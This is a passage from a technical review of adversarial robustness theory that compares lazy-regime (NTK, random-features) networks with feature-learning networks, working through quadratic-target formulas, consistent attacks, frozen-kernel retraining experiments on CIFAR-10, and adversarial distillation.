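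Crowding can thus contribute to vulnerability in a narrow network with fixed features, but it can't explain vulnerability in the very wide networks that the lazy-regime theorems describe. With 784 pixels and a million neurons, the squared overlaps of one pixel with all the others add up to less than 0.001, and the attacker gains about 0.04 per cent from them. Yet Montanari and Wu proved that random networks of fixed depth stay fragile at any width.

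Kernel machines are an even clearer exception. Tsilivis and Kempe use a kernel derived from infinitely wide networks, which have unlimited room for features. They split the kernel's predictions into patterns that are orthogonal on the training images, yet many of these patterns are fragile on their own. A linear classifier that averages 1,000 weak coordinates is also fragile, even though it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

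## The same task learned with fixed and with moving features

Kernel machines and feature-learning networks can both be fragile, but examples from different tasks don't show which kind of training makes a model more fragile on a given task. Dohmatob and Bietti compare the two on one task, simple enough to give exact formulas for each model's error and for how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. Where the two differ, the feature-learning network is more sensitive, but it is also the only one that learns the task correctly.

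### One target, three models

Each input has $d$ coordinates, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The model has to predict a number, not a class:

$$f_\star(x)=\sum_{k=1}^d \lambda_k\big((u_k\cdot x)^2-1\big).$$

The $u_k$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $\lambda_k\ge0$ sets how much the output depends on direction $u_k$. Subtracting 1 makes the average output zero. The data are unlimited and noise-free, so neither wrong labels nor a shortage of examples can cause fragility.

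The models are networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, each of which squares its weighted sum. In the fully trained network, gradient descent moves all the incoming weights. The random-features model keeps those weights at their random starting values and trains only the output weights. The NTK model is

$$f(x)=2\sum_{j=1}^m (a_j\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x)-c,$$

where the $w_j$ stay random and training sets the $a_j$ and $c$. Chizat and colleagues write the full tangent kernel of such a network as a sum of two parts, one for each layer. The random-features model corresponds to the output layer's part and this NTK model to the hidden layer's, so there are two fixed-feature models to compare with full training.

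Dohmatob and Bietti measure sensitivity by the average squared length of the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient's length is the rate at which the worst small perturbation changes the output, so this is a measure of adversarial sensitivity, but only for very small perturbations and averaged over inputs. They prefer it to the steepest slope found anywhere, which a few rare inputs can determine. Both quantities are then normalised:

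$$\text{error}=\frac{\mathbb E\,(f-f_\star)^2}{\mathbb E\, f_\star^2},\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla f\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla f_\star\|^2}.$$

A model that always outputs zero has error 1 and sensitivity 0. A perfect model has error 0 and sensitivity 1.

### The formulas

Let $\rho=m/d$ be the number of neurons per input coordinate, with both numbers large, and list the $\lambda_k$ from largest to smallest. The fully trained network finds the $m$ strongest directions and ignores the rest:

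$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\sum_{k\le m}\lambda_k^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2},\qquad \text{error}=1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The error formulas come from Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, who studied accuracy but not robustness. For the fixed-feature models the errors depend on how evenly the target spreads over the directions,

$$\beta=\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{d\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

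which is 1 if all directions matter equally and close to 0 if only a few matter. With random weights spread evenly over all directions and $\rho$ below 1,

$$\text{NTK error}=(1-\rho)^2(1-\beta)+(1-\rho)\beta,$$

$$\text{random-features error}=1-\frac{\beta\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

The random-features model does badly because its neurons have no preferred direction. Training only the output weights can make the model respond to the input's overall length, but hardly to the specific directions that matter.

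Dohmatob and Bietti found that error and sensitivity add up to 1, and they describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The reason is close to Pythagoras's theorem. For quadratic functions with average zero, the average squared gradient is always exactly twice the average squared output. A least-squares fit leaves an error that is uncorrelated with the fit, so

$$\mathbb E f_\star^2=\mathbb E f^2+\mathbb E(f-f_\star)^2 .$$

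Dividing by $\mathbb E f_\star^2$ gives sensitivity plus error equals 1.

Their printed formula for the sensitivity of the NTK model breaks this rule when $\beta$ is below 1. It reads

$$\frac{\rho+\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(\rho-\rho^2)\beta}{2},$$

which gives 0.375 for $\rho=\tfrac12$ and $\beta=0$, where the error formula gives 0.25. The two figures belong to different weights. The proof uses values of $a_j$ that give some terms of the function half their best strength, and a model with those weights would have an error of 0.375. With the least-squares weights, the error is 0.25 and the sensitivity 0.75. For a target that is equal in all directions the discrepancy vanishes.

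### Half as many neurons as inputs

The table compares two targets at $\rho=\tfrac12$, one that depends equally on all directions and one that depends on a single direction. The last column gives the part of the sensitivity that comes from perturbations that don't change the target's value. Its entries are calculated directly from the fitted functions and aren't in the paper.

| Target | Model | Error | Sensitivity | Part not shared with the target |
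|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equal | Fully trained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All directions equal | NTK | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All directions equal | Random features | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| One direction | Fully trained | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One direction | NTK | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| One direction | Random features | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 |

When all directions matter equally, any half of them is as good as any other, so feature learning doesn't make the fully trained network better than the NTK model, which uses a random half.

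With a single direction $u$, the fully trained network recovers the target exactly. The NTK model can't, because every term in it multiplies something by $w_j\cdot x$, and the $w_j$ span only half the space. Let $v$ be the part of $u$ that lies outside that span. It has about half of $u$'s squared length. The best NTK fit is then, up to a constant,

$$f(x)=(u\cdot x)^2-(v\cdot x)^2 .$$

The second term is the model's mistake. An attacker who moves the input at right angles to $u$, but partly along $v$, changes the model's output without changing the correct answer. This can't happen with the fully trained network. By the usual measure, the least sensitive model in the table is the one that has learned almost nothing. Feature learning has made the model more sensitive (1 against 0.75), but its output now changes only when the correct answer does.

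The trade-off is also limited to least-squares fits. Halving the fully trained network's output raises its error to 0.25 and lowers its sensitivity to 0.25. The network then has the same error as the NTK model but is a third as sensitive.

The gap between the NTK model and the fully trained network disappears once there are at least as many neurons as inputs, because both then reproduce the target. Ghorbani and colleagues chose quadratic targets partly because these suit the NTK best. They expect the gap to persist in wider networks on harder functions, since an NTK model with a number of neurons proportional to $d$ can't fit targets of third or higher order well.

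The second limit seems to me the more serious one for a theory of adversarial examples, so it is worth spelling out.

In this set-up, the average squared gradient is twice the average squared output for every model, so sensitivity measures only how large a model's output is. It can't be used to tell whether one kind of training produces steeper functions of the same size. The true function is also steep. With 450 inputs, a typical input has a length of about 21, and a step of 0.71 along the gradient, or 3 per cent of that length, is enough to change the correct answer by its typical size.

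### Sensitivity that the true function shares

In image classification, the correct label is supposed to stay the same within the perturbation radius, so any change in prediction is the model's mistake. In theoretical models, the perturbation often changes the correct answer too, and the usual robust error counts these cases together with the model's mistakes. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) separate the two in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They call an attack consistent if it flips the model's prediction but leaves the true function's score unchanged.

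For linear classifiers the distinction has a simple geometry. Let the true weights be $w_\star$ and the model's weights $\hat w$. A consistent attack has to move at right angles to $w_\star$, so it can use only $\hat w_\perp$, the part of $\hat w$ at right angles to $w_\star$. With an $\ell_2$ radius $r$, such an attack exists if and only if

$$r\,\|\hat w_\perp\|\ge|\hat w\cdot x|,$$

whereas an unrestricted attack needs only $r\,\|\hat w\|\ge|\hat w\cdot x|$.

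When inputs have 784 normally distributed coordinates and a length of about 1, an unrestricted attack of radius 0.1 can flip the prediction on 99.5 per cent of them, whatever the model's weights. Consistent attacks exist for about 31 per cent of inputs if the model's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true ones, and for none if the model is perfect. The usual measure counts unrestricted attacks, so by that measure a perfect classifier looks as fragile as any other.

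The 31 per cent figure also shows that an attacker needs little misalignment. Vilucchio and colleagues find that, in the limit of very high dimension, a typical model is open to consistent attacks on almost every input unless its weights match the true weights perfectly. Their definition of a consistent attack is strict because it excludes attacks that change the true score but not the true label. The consistent error is therefore a lower bound on the vulnerability that matters in practice, and the usual robust error is an upper bound.

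By this distinction, feature learning does better than fixed features when the target depends on few directions, as in the table. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound for the NTK on sparse data is consistent with this, since fixed random features there respond to directions that are absent from the input. But feature learning doesn't always do better. Networks that average many clusters have also learned features, and attackers can fool them with perturbations much too small to change the correct label.

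### The function left over from initialisation

The NTK model above starts from zero output. A real lazy network starts from a random function,

$$f_0(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m z_j\,(w_j\cdot x)^2,$$

where the output weights $z_j$ are random with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, and each $w_j$ has a length of about 1. Dohmatob and Bietti's theorem for the lazy model, which keeps $f_0$ and trains a correction to it, has two parts:

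$$\text{error}_{\text{lazy}}=\text{error}_{\text{NTK}},\qquad \text{sensitivity}_{\text{lazy}}=\text{sensitivity}_{\text{NTK}}+\text{sensitivity}(f_0).$$

On this account the initial function makes the network easier to fool at no cost in accuracy.

The size of the extra term depends on how large the target is compared with the random function. The $z_j$ are independent, so the neurons' contributions to the average squared gradient simply add up, to about 4. For the target the figure is $4\sum_k\lambda_k^2$. The normalised sensitivity of $f_0$ is therefore about $1/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, in agreement with the theorem in the paper's appendix. In the simulations, with 450 inputs, this comes to about 1 in the setting that Dohmatob and Bietti label small initialisation and about 451 in the one they label large. (One line of the appendix implies values some 450 times smaller, but it mistakenly sets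 the slope of the neurons' response to zero.)

However, the second part of the theorem can't hold for a fully fitted model. The NTK model can represent the initial function, with $a_j=z_jw_j/2$. Least-squares training can therefore cancel it completely, and the final function is the same as if the network had started from zero. The extra term appears because the published proof computes the sensitivity of the learned correction alone, which has to contain $-f_0$. Dohmatob and Bietti themselves reach the same conclusion for random features, where the trained model doesn't depend on its starting point if there is no penalty on the weights.

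They report that simulations with a million examples matched the theorem. A quadratic function of 450 inputs has only about 100,000 coefficients, so fitting a million noise-free examples exactly would have removed $f_0$. The extra sensitivity in the plots would then have to come from something else, such as stopping training early or measuring only the correction.

Incomplete training leaves some of the initial function in the model. If there are enough neurons to fit the target, and training has completed 90 per cent of the change in every part of the function, the model is 0.9 times the target plus 0.1 times $f_0$. With the small initialisation, its error is 0.02 and its sensitivity is 0.82. With the large one, its error is about 4.5 and its sensitivity is about 5.3. The leftover function reduces accuracy as much as it increases sensitivity, because error and sensitivity rise together for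 these quadratic functions. Both also get worse in Dohmatob and Bietti's result for random features with a weight penalty, which they use as a stand-in for early stopping.

In classification, by contrast, a prediction stays correct as long as its sign is correct. The initial function can therefore reduce robust accuracy without changing clean accuracy, as in the networks of Wang and colleagues. Dohmatob and Bietti intended their theorem to describe this effect.

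Full training replaces the initial function altogether. Whether this raises or lowers sensitivity again depends on the size of the target. The trained network is more sensitive than the random one it started from if $\sum_k\lambda_k^2$ is well above 1, and less sensitive if it is well below 1. In the latter case, training reduces sensitivity by a factor of about 451 in the large-initialisation setting when there are enough neurons.

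### Width, depth and the scale of the weights

*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examines how architecture affects sensitivity in both regimes. It measures the average change in a network's output when the input moves in a random direction, which is a much milder test than an attack that follows the gradient.

For lazy ReLU networks with $L$ layers of width $m$, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, they proved upper bounds on this change per unit of perturbation. With He initialisation, a common choice that keeps the signal's strength steady from layer to layer, the bound is of the order

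$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}} .$$

As the width $m$ grows, the first term rises until $m=L^3/2$ and then falls towards zero. For ten layers, the peak is at a width of 500 neurons if the constants are 1. Zhu and colleagues use this to reconcile earlier papers that disagreed about whether extra width helps or hurts. The bound is only an upper limit, so a rise in it doesn't prove that narrow networks become more sensitive as they widen.

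Depth makes this bound worse. LeCun initialisation, which uses smaller random weights, multiplies the same expression by $(\sqrt2/2)^{L-2}$, a factor that falls exponentially with depth and is one sixteenth for ten layers. At least at the start of training, this reduction doesn't make predictions more robust, because the output shrinks by the same factor. Each ReLU layer halves the squared signal, and the smaller weights don't make up for it. An attacker therefore needs a step of the same length as before to flip the sign of the output.

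Outside the lazy regime, Zhu and colleagues give bounds only for networks with one hidden layer, early in training. Greater width improves robustness there too. These results don't show which regime is more robust, because a lower upper bound doesn't imply lower sensitivity and the measure is defined slightly differently in each regime.

### Units that act as features or as prototypes

Another line of work varies how many hidden units contribute to a decision. A dense associative memory, also known as a dense Hopfield network, stores a set of patterns and compares an input with each of them. It raises the overlaps to a power before adding them up. *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, a 2026 review, describes the effect of the power: 

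at small powers several stored patterns act together, like distributed features, while at large powers the pattern closest to the input decides, like a prototype.

Suppose an input has an overlap of 0.9 with one stored pattern and 0.05 with each of 50 others. If we add the overlaps, the 50 weak ones contribute 2.5 and outweigh the strong one. If we cube them first, the weak ones contribute about 0.006 in total and the strong one 0.73, so an attacker gains little by nudging the input towards many patterns at once. Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU protects the cluster classifiers in a similar way.

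Krotov and Hopfield tested such networks in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017). According to *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), one experiment used gradient descent to turn random noise into images that the network classified with extreme confidence, and people could recognise these images as examples of the class. Another experiment moved real images to the decision boundary. Networks with high powers resisted adversarial examples made for networks with lower powers, but attacks computed on the high-power networks themselves still fooled them. This second experiment therefore doesn't fully support the 2017 paper's title.

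These results concern how units respond, not whether their weights change during training. A dense memory can learn its stored patterns, but a Gaussian kernel machine that keeps the training examples is a prototype model with no learned features. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* also warns that robustness in a dense associative memory doesn't imply that other networks with high-power activations are robust.

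How the network fits its data also matters. In his doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), Thériault studied dense Hopfield networks that learn from data generated by another network of the same kind. He derived an exact formula for the learner's adversarial robustness in the noise-free limit and used it to explain why robustness changes with the learning regime. "Regime" here refers to how the network represents its data, from memorising examples to learning the underlying pattern, not to the lazy and feature-learning regimes.

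### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

The cleanest experiment would move one network gradually from lazy training to feature learning and measure robust accuracy along the way. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) varied the regime this way by changing the size of the starting weights. The networks received the sines and cosines of two angles, but the correct answer depended only on the signs of the sines. Networks with small starting weights learned to ignore the cosines and gave correct answers in a region of inputs withheld from training. Lazy networks mixed all four inputs at random into 100 hidden neurons and failed there.

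A network whose output doesn't depend on the cosines can't be fooled by changing them, so feature learning ought to remove one way to attack the network, as it does for the quadratic target. But the comparison tested generalisation, and robust accuracy could behave differently. Brandon and colleagues also found that trained networks stretch their hidden representation near the class boundaries and compress it elsewhere. Average sensitivity is therefore a poor substitute for robust accuracy, because a classifier that is steep only in a narrow band around the boundary can have a large average gradient and still withstand attacks on most inputs.

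A fair comparison requires the two networks to have the same clean accuracy. In the quadratic example, the ranking of the NTK model and the fully trained network reversed once their errors were equal. On real images the accuracy gap can be close to 30 percentage points, as with the lazy VGG-11 of Chizat and colleagues. An experimenter could stop training the more accurate network early, or count only the images that both networks classify correctly before the attack. Neither method is perfect. For example, a network stopped early may not have finished changing its features.

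Multiplying a classifier's output by 10 makes its gradient 10 times as long without changing any prediction, so gradients mean little unless they are compared with the size of the output. Output scale also controls how far the weights have to move, so it determines whether the features stay fixed or move, and is also a possible confounder. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, robustness returned once the weights could move further, but the learned output could grow at the same time.

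For the same reason, all the networks should start from zero output. Otherwise the lazy networks keep more of their steep, random initial function, and the experiment measures how much of that function remains after training instead of the effect of the features.

The models should also have the same width, though models of the same width can differ in capacity. With $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the random-features model has $m$ trainable parameters and the NTK model has about $md$. Because of this difference, on the single-direction target with half as many neurons as inputs, the random-features model has an error of about 1 and the NTK model has an error of 0.25, although both have fixed hidden features. The result should also hold at several widths, because the gap between the NTK model and full training disappeared once there were as many neurons as inputs.

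Finally, the comparison has to use attacks of the same radius and norm, each computed on the network being tested. High-power dense memories, for example, looked robust to attacks computed on other networks but not to attacks computed on them directly. Gradient attacks can also stall where a network's response is nearly flat, so a model with high powers or many inactive neurons may seem robust only because the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Running several kinds of attack, including some that don't use gradients, would reduce that risk.

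## What robust training changes in the features

Adversarial training could make a network robust by giving its neurons new features, or by changing how the output combines the features they already have. An experimenter can separate the two by freezing the features, retraining only the weights that combine them, and comparing the results for features from different networks.

### Reweighting features chosen in advance

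Reweighting alone can make some models more robust. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, trained kernel machines adversarially, with a kernel chosen in advance. They let the attacker perturb the list of fixed functions $\varphi(x)$ instead of the input $x$. The worst squared error that the attacker can cause then has an exact formula,

$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\,\|f\|\big)^2,$$

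where $\delta$ is the largest change allowed in $\varphi(x)$ and $\|f\|$ is the length of the weight vector on those functions. Training on this loss favours short weight vectors, which limit how fast the output can change. Small changes in $x$ cause only small changes in $\varphi(x)$ for common kernels, so the method also protects against attacks on the input.

On Abalone, a regression dataset of shellfish measurements, predictions were scored by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Ordinary kernel regression scored 0.57 on clean inputs and 0.26 under $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 0.1. The adversarially trained kernel machine had the same score on clean inputs but scored 0.39 under attack. Cross-validation chose the kernel width for each method, so the widths may have differed, but neither method had hidden features to learn.

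Images are much harder than the Abalone dataset, which has only a handful of input variables. When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust features of a fixed kernel, they could not build a classifier for the ten MNIST digits that was both accurate and robust.

### Freezing a network partway through training

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, ran the freeze-and-retrain test on images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, using either standard or adversarial training. They then froze the empirical NTK at the current weights $w_t$ and trained a new model for another 100 epochs:

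$$f_{\text{centred}}(x)=\nabla_w f(w_t,x)\cdot(w-w_t).$$

This centred model starts from zero output, so the first stage of training can influence it only through the kernel. All the weights $w$ still change, but each one now only scales its own fixed function of $x$. Because the network has millions of weights, this gives the model far more freedom than retraining the last layer would. Loo and colleagues also froze the running statistics of batch normalisation, because changing them would have changed the functions.

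The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The attack was PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255. For comparison, ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.6 per cent clean accuracy and 51.8 per cent robust accuracy.

| Kernel frozen | Clean, standard retraining | Robust, standard retraining | Clean, adversarial retraining | Robust, adversarial retraining |
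|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random starting weights | 34.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| After standard training | 85.1 | 41.4 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| After adversarial training | 79.7 | 55.5 | 81.2 | 57.5 |

With the kernel from adversarial training, the retrained model reached a robust accuracy of 55.5 per cent, even though the second stage used only clean images. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure reached 27.4 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for ordinary adversarial training. A model can therefore gain robustness from the features it is given, without training on adversarial examples itself.

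The kernel from standard training gave more surprising results. The original network had almost no robust accuracy, but standard retraining on its frozen kernel gave 41.4 per cent, though with a large spread of about 10 points between runs. Adversarial retraining on the same kernel gave 76.2 per cent, the best result in the study. Taken at face value, these results mean that features from standard training are enough for a robust classifier if the model combines them differently.

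Loo and colleagues report that their findings also held at a radius of 8/255. Standard retraining reached 32.3 per cent robust accuracy on the standard kernel and 49.2 per cent on the adversarial kernel, compared with 35.8 per cent for ordinary adversarial training.

Reweighting the random features by adversarial retraining gave a robust accuracy of only 6.3 per cent, below the 10 per cent from giving every image the same label. Some of this failure may come from slow training, so it does not prove that the initial kernel has no robust solution. Even standard retraining on that kernel reached a clean accuracy of only 34.1 per cent, and Chizat and colleagues had found that linearised networks can be very slow to fit their training data.

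### An initial kernel and a learned kernel

All the retrained models in the table have fixed features during the second stage, but only those on the initial kernel have no learned features. The architecture and random starting weights determine the initial kernel, and a kernel frozen after training also depends on the training images and labels. With the same architecture and standard retraining, clean accuracy was 34.1 per cent on the initial kernel and 85.1 per cent on the kernel from standard training.

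The 76.2 per cent result comes from a kernel learned over 100 epochs, so it is not evidence about robustness without feature learning. It also doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound for the NTK, which concerns features fixed at random starting weights. The convergence proofs for adversarial training near initialisation don't apply to it either.

Loo and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between the two kinds of model. Adversarial examples computed on the initial kernel did not fool fully trained networks at all. They conclude that theories based on the initial kernel may not describe adversarial examples in practical networks. Tsilivis and Kempe had fooled trained networks with such attacks, but those networks were close to the lazy regime. The ResNet-18's initial kernel was also a poor classifier, so attacks on it may have contained little information about the classes,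 and a kernel with higher clean accuracy might produce attacks that transfer better.

### Fragility left over from early training

A fragile network can have a kernel that supports a fairly robust classifier. To find out why, Loo and colleagues trained a second model on the same frozen kernel, adding back $f(w_t,x)$, the output the network had already learned. On kernels from standard training, this model had little or no robust accuracy. It has the same features as the centred model, so the fragility must come from the output the network had learned before the freeze.

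That output comes from many different kernels. With squared error, the prediction after training for a time $T$ is

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\frac1n\int_0^T\sum_{i=1}^n K_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big)\,dt,$$

where $K_t$ is the empirical NTK at time $t$. Each kernel contributes in proportion to the training errors that remain at that moment. The errors are largest early on, when the features have had little time to improve, so early kernels determine much of the final prediction. In the experiments, the network had nearly fitted its training data by about epoch 30, which is also when its kernel became most robust. The better kernel came too late to have much effect on the output.

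The transfer tests fit this account. During standard training, attacks built from the network's kernels transferred to the finished network increasingly well over the first 15 epochs and then gradually less well. This suggests that the finished network behaves more like some of its earlier kernels than like its final one.

Retraining on the final kernel may help because training aligns the kernel with the labels. A new model can then fit the labels mainly through features with large eigenvalues, which in Tsilivis and Kempe's fixed kernels were mostly the robust ones. On this account, standard training improves the features, and the network is fragile because it fitted most of the data before the features improved.

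### Reasons to doubt the 76 per cent

Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for why adversarial retraining on the standard kernel gives high robust accuracy. They suggest that learning the overall structure of the task before fitting local details may help, or that adversarial training is more stable when only linear weights change. They also warn that PGD was designed to fool ordinary networks and may not be a strong enough test of centred networks.

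When a ReLU neuron with output $a\max(0,b\cdot x)$ switches on, its output changes continuously, but the frozen function that belongs to $b$ jumps from zero to $ax$. The centred model is therefore a discontinuous function of the input, and its gradient does not reflect the jumps. PGD could miss a nearby adversarial example on the other side of a jump, and adversarial training with PGD could even train the model to rely on jumps that PGD doesn't detect.

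PGD works on some centred models, since it reduced accuracy on the initial kernel to zero. But the 76.2 per cent figure would be easier to trust if the model also withstood adversarial examples made for other networks and attacks that don't use its gradients.

A further test by Loo and colleagues raises the same doubt. They trained networks adversarially for 10 epochs, then compared ways of continuing on clean images. With a frozen kernel, the centred model reached 62.1 per cent robust accuracy. They also let the kernel change, using ordinary gradient descent with a very small learning rate and subtracting the earlier output so that the new model again started from zero. Clean accuracy was almost the same, but robust accuracy was only 45.0 per cent.

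The kernel had hardly changed in the second case. Loo and colleagues measured a distance of 0.014, where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two kernels' tables of values, and 0 means the tables are proportional. They conclude that the features must stay frozen to keep their full robustness. The result could also mean that PGD is better at finding adversarial examples for ordinary networks than for linearised ones.

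### How the kernel moves under each kind of training

Loo and colleagues tracked the kernel on 500 training images. Under both standard and adversarial training, it changed rapidly at first and came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels differed. They also trained some networks with standard training for 50 epochs before switching to adversarial training. The kernel changed again after the switch, but much more slowly than at the start of training. This suggests that the standard kernel is more like the adversarial one than like the random one, as one would expect if adversarial training mainly corrects features that already exist.

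Loo and colleagues also optimised images to match the four leading eigenvectors of each kernel. The images for the initial kernel looked like noise, those for the standard kernel showed some edges but were otherwise hard to interpret, and those for the adversarial kernel clearly resembled particular classes. The researchers see this as support for feature purification. The images show that the dominant features changed, but not whether the change consisted of removing dense mixtures.

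Tsilivis and Kempe made similar measurements on a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. They computed the kernel on the current batch of training images, which includes the perturbations in adversarial training. The kernel rotated further during adversarial training than during standard training, but it settled after a few epochs. The rest of adversarial training may therefore resemble training on a nearly fixed kernel. The results on MNIST were similar.

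The norm of the standard kernel also kept growing, and ended up orders of magnitude larger than that of the adversarial kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe find this unsurprising, because a kernel measures similarity and a robust model should less readily treat two images as similar. But the rotation is better evidence that the features themselves changed, because unlike the norm, it doesn't depend on the scale of the output.

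Adversarial training also changed the relative importance of the features. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the 20 largest eigenvalues accounted for a larger share of the sum of squared eigenvalues under adversarial training. They infer that the network comes to depend more on robust features, because the features with the largest eigenvalues were mostly robust in fixed kernels.

Loo and colleagues found that their adversarial kernels had a higher effective rank, which measures how evenly the eigenvalues are spread. This is compatible with the top 20 eigenvalues holding a larger share of the sum of squared eigenvalues, although the two results seem opposed. For example, if a kernel has 20 eigenvalues of 1 and 480 of 0.05, the top 20 account for 94 per cent of that sum, and the effective rank is about 225. If a kernel has 60 eigenvalues of 1 and no others, the top 20 account for only 33 per cent,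 and the effective rank is 60. Adversarial training could therefore strengthen the leading features while also spreading some weight over many weak ones.

### When the directions from standard training are enough

*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2024) proves that in some problems standard training finds all the directions that a robust predictor needs. In a multi-index model, the input $x$ has $d$ coordinates, but the average answer depends only on its components $Ux$ along a few directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$. The trained model predicts a number, and the attacker tries to maximize the squared error with an $\ell_2$ perturbation.

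Take any predictor $f$ and average it over everything except the relevant components:

$$h(Ux)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid Ux\big].$$

By the theorem, the expected error of $h$ under attack is never larger than that of $f$. If an attacker chooses a perturbation along the relevant directions without seeing the rest of the input, the squared error of $f$, averaged over the rest, is at least as large as that of $h$, because averaging predictions cannot increase squared error. An attacker who sees the whole input can do at least as much damage to $f$, but gains nothing against $h$, which ignores the rest.

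For example, let the true answer be $u\cdot x$, and let $f(x)=u\cdot x+0.5\,v\cdot x$, where $v$ is an irrelevant direction at right angles to $u$. A perturbation of length $r$ can change $f$ by up to about $1.12r$. Averaging removes the second term, which reduces this maximum change to $r$ and eliminates the clean error.

The first layer of a network can therefore learn the relevant directions through standard training, and only the second layer needs adversarial training. Once the first layer has found the directions, the number of examples the second stage needs doesn't depend on $d$. In simulations with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, this order worked better than training every layer adversarially from a random start, which can fail to find the low-dimensional structure. The second layer can favour robust directions over fragile ones only if the task contains robust directions, so the theorem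 guarantees the best attainable robustness, which may still be poor.

The theorem depends on the norm. When an attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget, the part of a perturbation that lies along the relevant directions is never longer than the whole perturbation. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it can be longer. Let $u=(0.8,0.6)$ and let the attacker change each coordinate by at most $r$. Changing both by $r$ changes $u\cdot x$ by $1.4r$, but a perturbation along $u$ can change it by at most $1.25r$. The proof therefore doesn't cover the $\ell_\infty$ attacks in the experiments of Loo and colleagues.

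The data assumption is more restrictive. It requires the relevant components and the answer to be jointly independent of all other components. This rules out inputs that contain the same information in a form that is harder to change. Suppose the answer is $u\cdot x$, but another component $v\cdot x$ equals ten times $u\cdot x$ plus a little noise. Then $(v\cdot x)/10$ is almost as accurate and ten times as hard to change. Standard training that found only $u$ would miss this more robust direction. Images often contain several cues to the same class, such as the shape of an animal and the texture of its fur, so the assumption is unlikely to hold for them.

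### When standard training neglects the robust feature

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* studies data with this kind of redundancy. Each image contains a strong, robust cue in a few patches and a weak, fragile cue in many. In the paper's simulation, one patch has a robust cue of strength 2 and fifteen patches have a fragile cue of strength 1.

Both cues predict the class. Early in training, a neuron's output grows with the cube of a weak signal, and how fast it learns a cue depends on the sum of that cue's cubed strengths. This sum is $2^3=8$ for the robust cue and $15\times1^3=15$ for the fragile one, so the network learns the fragile cue first. Once that cue is enough to classify the training images, little error remains to drive learning of the robust cue.

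Adversarial training begins the same way, but once the network relies on the fragile cue, the attack starts to target it. The perturbation radius in the simulation is 1.2, which is enough to erase a cue of strength 1 but leaves at least 0.8 of a cue of strength 2. The fragile feature stops growing, while the robust one continues to grow. Robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise.

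Here the hidden features do have to change, because standard training leaves the weights for the robust cue very small, and retraining only the last layer would give it little robust signal to use. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), standard networks likewise learned mainly non-robust features, and adversarial training strengthened the robust ones. The theorems cover only two-layer networks and attacks that take one gradient step.

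The good results on the standard kernel seem to give only limited support to the view that standard features are enough, because the NTK includes a function for every hidden weight. A model retrained on these functions can use a cue that the neurons themselves barely represent. Adversarially retraining only the output layer, with all the hidden layers frozen, would test more directly whether the standard network had learned the robust cue.

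### When a robust feature is not enough

A network can learn a robust feature and still be fragile because of what else it learns. Lee and Chung study adversarial distillation, in which a student network trains on perturbed images to match a robust teacher's probabilities. They looked for CIFAR-10 training images that 60 robustly trained networks of the same architecture all got wrong, and found 5,217 out of 50,000 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. Other architectures could learn many of these images, so the images were not simply mislabelled.

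In their theoretical model, most training examples contain a robust feature that the student can represent. If all of them do, adversarial training makes the student robust. If a few contain only a feature it can't represent, the student still learns the first feature but fits those few examples by memorising their random noise. The perturbation radius is larger than the typical noise in each coordinate, so an attacker can add a memorised noise pattern to a new image and outweigh the robust feature. Robust error is then at least about one half, even on new images that contain the feature the student learned.

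An uncertain teacher prevents the student from memorising noise. If the teacher gives each class a probability of one half on a difficult image, the student already matches it with an output of zero, so matching the teacher does not require memorising the noise. A confident teacher has almost the same effect as the original labels.

Lee and Chung compared a confident and an uncertain teacher on CIFAR-10, using five distillation methods. The confident teacher's students averaged 42.5 per cent robust accuracy under PGD, down 7.2 points from their peak, while the uncertain teacher's students averaged 55.0 per cent, down only 0.5 points. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but across a wide range of teachers, those that were more uncertain on the difficult images tended to have more robust students.

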